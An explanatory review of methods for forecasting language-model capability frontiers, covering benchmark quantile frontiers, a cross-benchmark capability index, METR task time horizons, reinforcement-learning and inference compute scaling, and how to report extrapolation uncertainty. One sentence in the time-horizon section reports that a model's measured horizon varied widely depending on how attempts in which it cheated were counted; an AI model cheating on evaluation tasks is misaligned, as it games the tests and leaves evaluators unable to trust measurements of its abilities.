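Pooling models from many developers mixes their training recipes, but it also makes a frontier easy to test. A researcher can draw it through the models available at one date, wait for others to release new ones, and count how many land above it. Three groups have done roughly this for language models. One drew frontiers for single benchmarks, another combined dozens of benchmarks into an index, and the third measured the length of the tasks a model can finish.

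### A frontier that 2 percent of models should cross

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 7,000 language models on six benchmarks. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B. They plotted the scores against the compute used to train each base model, so all versions of Llama 3 8B have the same compute value, regardless of fine-tuning.

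Zhang and colleagues did not fit a curve to the best model at each level of compute, because such a curve would depend partly on how many models people had uploaded. It would also follow outliers. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

They used quantile regression instead, which fits a curve that leaves a chosen share of the data below it at every point on the horizontal axis. They chose 98%. The method works by minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes the two kinds of miss unequally:

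loss = 0.98 · (score − curve) for a model above the curve

loss = 0.02 · (curve − score) for a model below it

A model 10 points above the curve therefore adds 9.8 to the loss, while one 10 points below adds only 0.2. Suppose 100 models share the same compute and three of them score above the curve. Raising the curve by one point reduces the loss from those three by 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 and increases the loss from the other 97 by 97 × 0.02 = 1.94, so the fitted curve moves up. With only one model above, raising the curve would reduce the loss by 0.98 and increase it by 1.98, so the fitted curve moves down. The two changes are equal when exactly two of the 100 models are above the curve.

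Unlike a record, this quantile doesn't tend to rise just because people report more models, but it does depend on which models they report. If hobbyists uploaded hundreds of weak models, the 98th percentile would fall even though the best models were as good as before. Zhang and colleagues accept that the curve describes only reported models.

The fitted curves are sigmoids in the logarithm of compute. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimated 98th-percentile score is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

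### What the coverage test can and cannot detect

Zhang and colleagues divided the models from a public leaderboard into four periods: one up to June 2024 and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period's models and tested it on the next period's. Coverage is the share of new models on or below the old curve, and coverage error is that share minus 98%. If 10 of 200 new models are above the curve, coverage is 95% and the error is −3 percentage points.

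The coverage error stayed within 2 points in either direction on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On MATH Level 5, too many new models beat the old curve, and the frontier kept rising. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval.

The 2-point result is weaker than it sounds because coverage can't exceed 100%, which limits the error to +2 points even if the curve is 40 points too high. The test can therefore detect only a frontier that is too low, and an error of −2 points means that twice as many models crossed the curve as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the average absolute coverage error on later models was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Using compute clearly reduced the error, but the flat line would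 have done much worse on a stricter measure.

The time between fitting and testing was also short, and many of the "new" models were built on old base models. More than 100 models in each period were versions of Llama 3 8B. The frontier for a single base model is unlikely to move much in three months unless people learn to fine-tune it better.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, some from new families. The old curves mostly still lay above the best new scores, except on MATH Level 5, where the frontier had risen mainly at high compute. This test is better evidence of stability because it covers a longer period, but a curve that was far too high would also pass it.

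Fine-tuning probably explains which frontiers moved. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, base models scored far below the fine-tuned frontier, but on the other four benchmarks the gap was much smaller. When most of a score comes from what developers do after the main training run, better methods can raise the frontier without more of the compute shown on the horizontal axis.

In the tests between periods, Zhang and colleagues scored new models only where their compute overlapped with that of the models used for the fit, to avoid extrapolating. The results therefore show how much a frontier drifts over time at levels of compute the fit already covered, but none of this tests an extension to more compute.

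In a separate fit by model size, the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates. The MMLU-Pro rise is compatible with a stable frontier in compute because developers now train models of a given size on far more text. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2026 therefore typically used much more training compute than one from 2023.

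### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long trends, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope · (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In their fit, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%. On one with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they would score 0.4% and 20%. The easier benchmark separates GPT-4 from weaker models, while the harder one separates GPT-5 from stronger models. No model has to be tested on every benchmark,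 as long as enough models are tested on several.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily. Capability still rose roughly in a straight line among the models that set a record when they came out, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The scale is least certain at the top, the part that matters for a forecast. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it. A single number also doesn't capture specialization. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

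### A line drawn in September 2024

For their back-test, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the record models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the later records. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because later that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

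Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its data from September 2026, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models. The index rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others.

On these figures, the 2024 miss looks larger than "slightly" suggests. In mid-December 2024, the upper end of the 90% prediction interval around the line for non-reasoning models was 139.2, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Extended to August 2025, the line reaches about 138, nearly 12 points below GPT-5's score, a gap equal to almost two years of progress at the old rate. Part of the difference probably comes from where each line starts. The newer line begins with GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models in early 2023, and starting from such a high point makes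 the line flatter.

The slopes also depend on such choices. In an earlier analysis of data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI dated the change of pace to April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The slope after the change is nearly the same in both analyses, but the slope before it differs by a third.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) back-tested eight kinds of curve. The analysts fitted each curve to the first few models, measured how well it predicted the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They did this for the index, for METR's time horizons (described below) and for two indices of their own. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysts could not determine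 a growth rate.

The winning pair of lines had an unfair advantage, because using it requires knowing that reasoning models are a separate group, and nobody forecasting in the summer of 2024 could have known that. In a back-test, the curve is fitted only to earlier scores, but the person choosing the curve still knows what happened later.

### The record of November 2026

Epoch AI fitted the line for reasoning models to 13 record models, the last from June 2026, and marked every later date in its data as beyond the fitted range. For 9 November, the line gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for it two days later. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

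The old record was close to the line, and the new one is about six points above it, at the top of the interval. At 14 points a year, the line would have reached 174 in about April 2027. One model in 20 should land above a 90% interval even if the trend hasn't changed, so this score alone is weak evidence of a faster pace.

There is other evidence of an acceleration, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that the rate of progress has doubled since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the estimate.

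The index gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year. But choosing a start date after seeing the result exaggerates the change. To measure this kind of problem, Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores that rose at a constant rate and searched them for an acceleration. They found one in 38% of cases on average. When they simulated a real doubling of the pace, the same search usually found it within two or three months. The search is therefore more useful for flagging a possible acceleration than for confirming one.

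### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress in human working time, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

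For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · ln(horizon / task length)))

A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has a 78% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 30% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only 12 minutes. These success rates are averages over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

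METR then plots the horizons of the leading models by release date and fits an exponential. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The last column below uses each doubling time to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Implied horizon, end of 2026 |
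|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (original tasks) | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold | 124 hours |

Changing the starting year can shift the forecast by more than the published intervals suggest. Each interval covers uncertainty about one exponential, but not about which exponential to use.

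*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, published in January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress seemed faster, so Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

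Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to be careful with the faster trends. Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was.

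Progress didn't slow afterwards. The time horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 97 days. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere from 57 to 144 days.

### When models outgrow the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks were hard enough for it. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. By early 2026 even the enlarged collection was nearly exhausted, according to a METR progress report.

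At this end of the scale, small decisions have large effects. In March 2026, METR showed that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. If Opus 4.6 had performed better and succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. This is because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Even so, METR found that most reasonable alternatives gave estimates inside the published interval, and that the choice of tasks was a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

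Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in those times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

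Changing the tasks affects the slope. With the January task collection, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 went up. Much of that apparent acceleration came from replacing and adding tasks.

METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements on these tasks are unreliable above 16 hours. In June, its estimates for one model ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated, and it considered none of them robust. All three forecasts in the table above exceed 16 hours, as does Cotra's central estimate, so the tasks are too easy to show which forecast was right.

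METR published a new version in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A trend fitted to tasks that a program can check may therefore be of little use for predicting performance on research work, where success is harder to define.

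### Misses above and below the curve

| | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Later models used as a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Compute of the base model | One benchmark at a time | The next quarter's, at familiar compute | Stable on four benchmarks, too low on mathematics |
| Ho and colleagues | Release date | Index of 38 benchmarks | Those of the following year | Too low |
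| Cotra, using METR's data | Release date | Time horizon on one set of tasks | Those of early 2026 | Probably too low |

When a new model beats a frontier plotted against compute, either its recipe is better or its developers trained on something close to the test. The extra score can't come from a larger base model, because the comparison holds that compute fixed. A new model can beat a trend plotted against time because of more compute, a better recipe or a change in the tests, and the plot can't separate these causes. A trend over time can also continue for years while the return on compute falls, as long as spending or algorithmic progress speeds up enough to compensate.

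Scores below the line are harder to interpret in all three cases. Most models should fall below a 98th-percentile frontier, so Zhang and colleagues would need many new models to show clearly that theirs was too high. If the index or the time horizon stopped rising, progress might have slowed, but developers might also be keeping their best models private, or the tasks might be too easy to measure further progress.

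The consequences of a forecasting error depend on who relies on the forecast. A company that plans a training run from a frontier that is too low buys more compute than it needs, and if the frontier is too high, it pays for a model that misses its target. For people preparing safeguards, a trend that is too low is more dangerous, because the capability arrives before they are ready. A trend that is too high makes them act early, which also does some harm, but they can usually recover from it.

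All the projections here that clearly missed were too low. The three studies overlap a great deal, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than three independent studies would be. Reasoning models drove the gains in both the index and the time horizon, and training after the main run also drove the gains in mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. If progress next slows unexpectedly, projections of the index and the time horizon will probably both be too high.

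## Compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions

The frontiers that Zhang and colleagues fitted include only the compute used to train each base model. Developers also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Inference uses more compute each time the model answers a question.

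*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). That was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, the main run on large amounts of text, so including it would barely change the model's position on a logarithmic compute axis. But OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and reasoning models also use far more compute to answer questions (inference) than earlier models.

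### What a longer answer is worth

In the GPT-4 era, Epoch AI estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute on each answer, without losing performance.

| Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times | about 10-fold | Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as rhyming |
| 100 to 1,000 times | about 100-fold | Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts |
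| 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, seen only in programming and formal mathematics |

Conversely, on most tasks, 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute per answer at least tenfold.

Being able to check answers easily matters so much because it makes repeated attempts useful. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A better model that solves it 10% of the time needs about 19 attempts for the same chance. But if nobody can tell which attempt is right, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears. Epoch AI had low confidence in the last row of the table because it came from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

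Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives a newer estimate for GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. These counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

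Ruiloba Portilla got these figures by comparing different models, not by giving one model more and more tokens. The analysis grouped published results by training compute and token use, averaged the ten best scores in each group, and found where the averages crossed 70%. The models in different groups also had different recipes, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The figures also compare tokens rather than compute. If the larger models had 3.2 times as many parameters, as the Chinchilla rule implies, each of their tokens would take 3.2 times as much compute. The smaller models would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, not 14.4 times.

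A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and generally scored higher with the same number of tokens. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require using tools, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is estimated from only two settings, so the ratios are rough, but a single exchange rate between training compute and tokens is unlikely to hold for every test.

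### Two budgets on one axis

Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10 adds 10 points to a score, and that multiplying the number of tokens per answer by 14 also adds 10 points.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with 1,000 tokens per answer | Score with 14,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 30% | 40% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 50% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 60% |

If some developers test with short answers and others with long ones, models with the same training compute differ by 10 points. On a plot of performance against training compute alone, this difference looks like scatter, and the frontier runs through the models tested with long answers.

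If only the newest and largest model reasons at length, the plot shows 30%, 40% and then 60%, which looks like a sudden jump. A straight line fitted to these three scores predicts 88% at 10^27 FLOP, but the true score there would be 80% with long answers and 70% with short ones. The line is too steep because part of the last increase came from longer answers rather than more training compute. Repeating that gain would take another 14-fold increase in tokens. Longer answers probably also explain part of the jump in the capability index after the first reasoning models appeared.

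A low token limit on answers can also create a false plateau. If a problem takes at least 50,000 tokens of working and the test stops every model at 10,000, every model fails it, however much compute was used in training. Scores level off once the models can solve every problem that fits within the limit.

### Extending a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining. They combined existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL and fitted this sigmoid to its results:

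score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B, the efficiency term, determines how steeply the score rises around that point.

In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its score on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and continued training to 100,000. The later scores followed the curve closely. They also fitted a curve for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and its scores stayed on that curve as training continued to 45,000.

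This is a good result, but the test was easier than one might expect from the number of GPU-hours. Under the published coefficients, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The forecast rise was therefore at most 3 percentage points, and a forecast of no change would also have come close. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by up to 1.5 points either way.

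The choice of curve still made a large difference. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% in both cases. The two curves have the same form far above C_mid, so the difference comes from the early data. On a logarithmic compute axis, this power law can only flatten, whereas the real scores first rise faster and then level off. The power law that best fits that shape is probably close to a straight line, which implies a high ceiling.

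A sigmoid can't predict a collapse. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit. The forecasts worked for recipes that stayed stable, but an early curve may not show whether a recipe will stay stable.

### Early leaders with lower ceilings

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL runs that limited answers to about 14,000 tokens with runs that allowed about 32,000. The curve fitted to the shorter limit had a ceiling of 61.0% and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, while the curve for the longer limit had a ceiling of 64.5% and a midpoint of 11,272 GPU-hours. The table applies these curves to two runs that both start at 30%, a value chosen for illustration.

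| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| 35,000 | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of the study's first comparisons between methods, the run with the longer answer limit is almost 18 points behind, though it eventually scores higher. Longer answers take more compute, so the same number of GPU-hours covers fewer training steps. But the longer limit lets the model learn to solve problems that it couldn't finish within the shorter one, which probably explains the higher ceiling.

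Larger batches, which use more problems for each training step, have a similar effect. Small batches looked better early on, but increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the fitted ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. Runs with small batches also stopped improving on other tests while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising.

Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend choosing methods first by their fitted ceilings and then by their efficiency. This advice is sensible when the data show the curve levelling off. But at 4,000 GPU-hours, the run with longer answers has made only an eighth of its total gain, so data up to that point provide very little information about its ceiling.

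### Successors to ScaleRL

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test on the open model Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

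Within the fitted range, the straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other copy levelled off and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. The better curve therefore depended on the training data, even with the same model and method. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics tests but more erratic for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly avoided this difficulty by fitting scores on problems like those used in training.

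The data sometimes barely constrained the fitted ceilings. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the copy trained on both subjects had a ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. It scored 36.7% at step 200, so it had 11.8 points left to gain under the first fit but only 1.3 under the second. For the copy trained only on mathematics, the ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed.

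*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem. Most of its reinforcement-learning runs covered only the early part of the curve, and the data were enough to fit the sigmoid well for only one model size, 20 million parameters. The study therefore compared models at a fixed 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and the relationship became more regular as reinforcement-learning compute increased. Pretraining compute therefore still affects the score but doesn't determine it alone.

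### Has anyone measured the inference frontier?

Evaluators make most plots of score against inference cost by giving a model one large budget, recording when it succeeds, and counting the run as a failure at every budget below that point. Suppose a model with a budget of a million tokens uses the first 600,000 for reading and planning and finishes at 700,000. The plot shows a failure at 500,000, although the model might have succeeded with that budget if it had been told the limit. METR's plots of time horizon against cost have this weakness, so they probably underestimate what models can do at low cost and aren't true Pareto frontiers.

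A true frontier would help settle how much recent progress comes from spending more. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labor. The post illustrates the frontier of budget against time horizon with invented data. Estimating the real one would require tests that instruct models to perform as well as possible within each budget.

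The upper end is also hard to measure. Evaluators often report the score at which extra spending stops helping, but METR (2026) points out that this score is undefined if the curve never levels off.

METR (2026) proposes comparing models with people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than models. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, models given up to $10,000 per run had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The models worked alone, so the test doesn't show how much they help human researchers.

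### Scores with millions of tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
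|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The HealthBench results look more like a real plateau because all six models levelled off within the test's small usual budget, though a different set-up might still raise the scores.

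A plateau in one model's scores may not hold for the next model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every half-year of releases, the best scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, but that this number generally grew over time.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the token budget, a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks with five attempts each, so a single extra success during that doubling adds 1.7 points and makes a flat curve count as rising. They also counted an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks,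 so someone who can't check answers would get less from the larger budgets.

The clearest evidence of curves that had not levelled off comes from AISI's suite of short hacking challenges, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points. Further gains therefore soon become expensive, although an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

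The token budget also changes the trend over time. For models released over the past year, AISI found that time horizons on these challenges rose about 60% more steeply with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore be too low for anyone using the larger one. AISI has still kept the smaller limit for some comparisons, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

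## How to report the uncertainty of an extended frontier

Most intervals published with these projections cover only uncertainty in the coefficients of one chosen curve, but the larger errors often came from other sources. The six steps below account for more of those sources in the reported uncertainty, though none can make a distant forecast reliable.

### 1. State the observed range and test the target against it

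A report should give the lowest and highest values of the scores and of every input (compute, parameters, training data and date). It should draw the curve as a dashed line outside the range of the data.

Reporting the range of each input separately can hide a new combination. In the first section's example, a laboratory always trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a small model trained on far more text per parameter was unlike anything in its sample, even if its size and amount of text each fell within the sampled ranges.

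King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a 2006 paper on political forecasting, offer a test that catches this. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A target x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points:

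w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

Computing the hull is too slow to be practical with many inputs, but King and Zeng noticed that it isn't necessary. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can check within seconds whether such weights exist.

For the laboratory's models, the natural inputs are the logarithms of parameters and tokens. All the models lie on the line of 20 tokens per parameter, so every weighted average of them does too, and the new combination is outside the hull because it is off that line. Adding compute as a third input wouldn't change this, because its logarithm is the sum of the other two plus a constant.

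People ask questions that require extrapolation more often than they realize. King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly records of countries and asked what would happen if every full democracy became an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the altered records fell inside the convex hull of the real ones, so the rest required extrapolation.

A point inside the hull can still be in an empty region, so King and Zeng also measure distance. For each input, they divide the difference between two points by that input's range in the data, then average over the inputs. As a rule of thumb, they count the data points that are closer to the target than two data points typically are to each other. The five frontier models in the first section, at 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, are on average half a range apart. A target at 10^26 FLOP is a full range from the nearest one, so by this rule none of them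 provides much information about it.

King and Zeng also prove that if two curves agree at the center of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, their predictions can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) times the distance from the center, so the possible gap grows with distance. This limit is very loose. For the first section's two curves at 10^26 FLOP, it allows a roughly 20-fold difference in error, while the real difference is 1.6-fold. Distance can therefore be used to limit how wrong a forecast could be, but not to estimate its actual error.

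Someone who knew the true formula wouldn't need measures based on the data. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, argues that researchers are usually not certain of the formula, and that such measures are then much better than an assumption. That seems right for scaling curves, which have several candidate formulas.

Gaps in the data can also determine the result of a fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, refitted the Chinchilla formula to parts of three datasets. When the fit included only models with at most 18 training tokens per parameter, the estimated optimal ratio was below 18 for compute budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When it included only models with at least 22, the estimate was above 22.

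### 2. Resample whole families and give prediction intervals

The ordinary bootstrap treats every model as separate evidence. But models from one paper share code and data, and a hundred fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B share a base model. If n models come in families of m, and any two in the same family have correlation ρ, an average over all of them is only as precise as an average over this many independent models:

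n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 within families, 200 models in ten families of 20 are equivalent to about 19 independent models. An interval that accounts for this correlation is about 3.2 times as wide as one that treats all 200 as independent. To account for it, resampling should draw whole families at random, with repeats, and keep all the models in each family drawn. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports that Choshen and colleagues found in 2024 that fits improve substantially when they include checkpoints saved during training. Checkpoints from the same run should also be resampled together, because they are not independent runs.

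Resampling families works poorly when there are only a few of them. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) model the differences between families directly in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. In their formula, a model's ability is a family effect plus the effect of its size and training data, and benchmark scores depend on that ability. They prove that the estimates become accurate as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. Adding more models to the same few families would not give that guarantee.

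The report should give a prediction interval and say which kind of model it covers. An interval for the next model from a known developer is narrower than one for the first model from a new developer. Neither interval covers a developer whose approach is unlike all the others. Cai and colleagues call their families a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families.

Some common shortcuts give intervals that are too narrow. The particle-physics study *Predict before you train* refitted its curve to 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. These subsets overlap so much that their averages vary only half as much as averages from new samples would.

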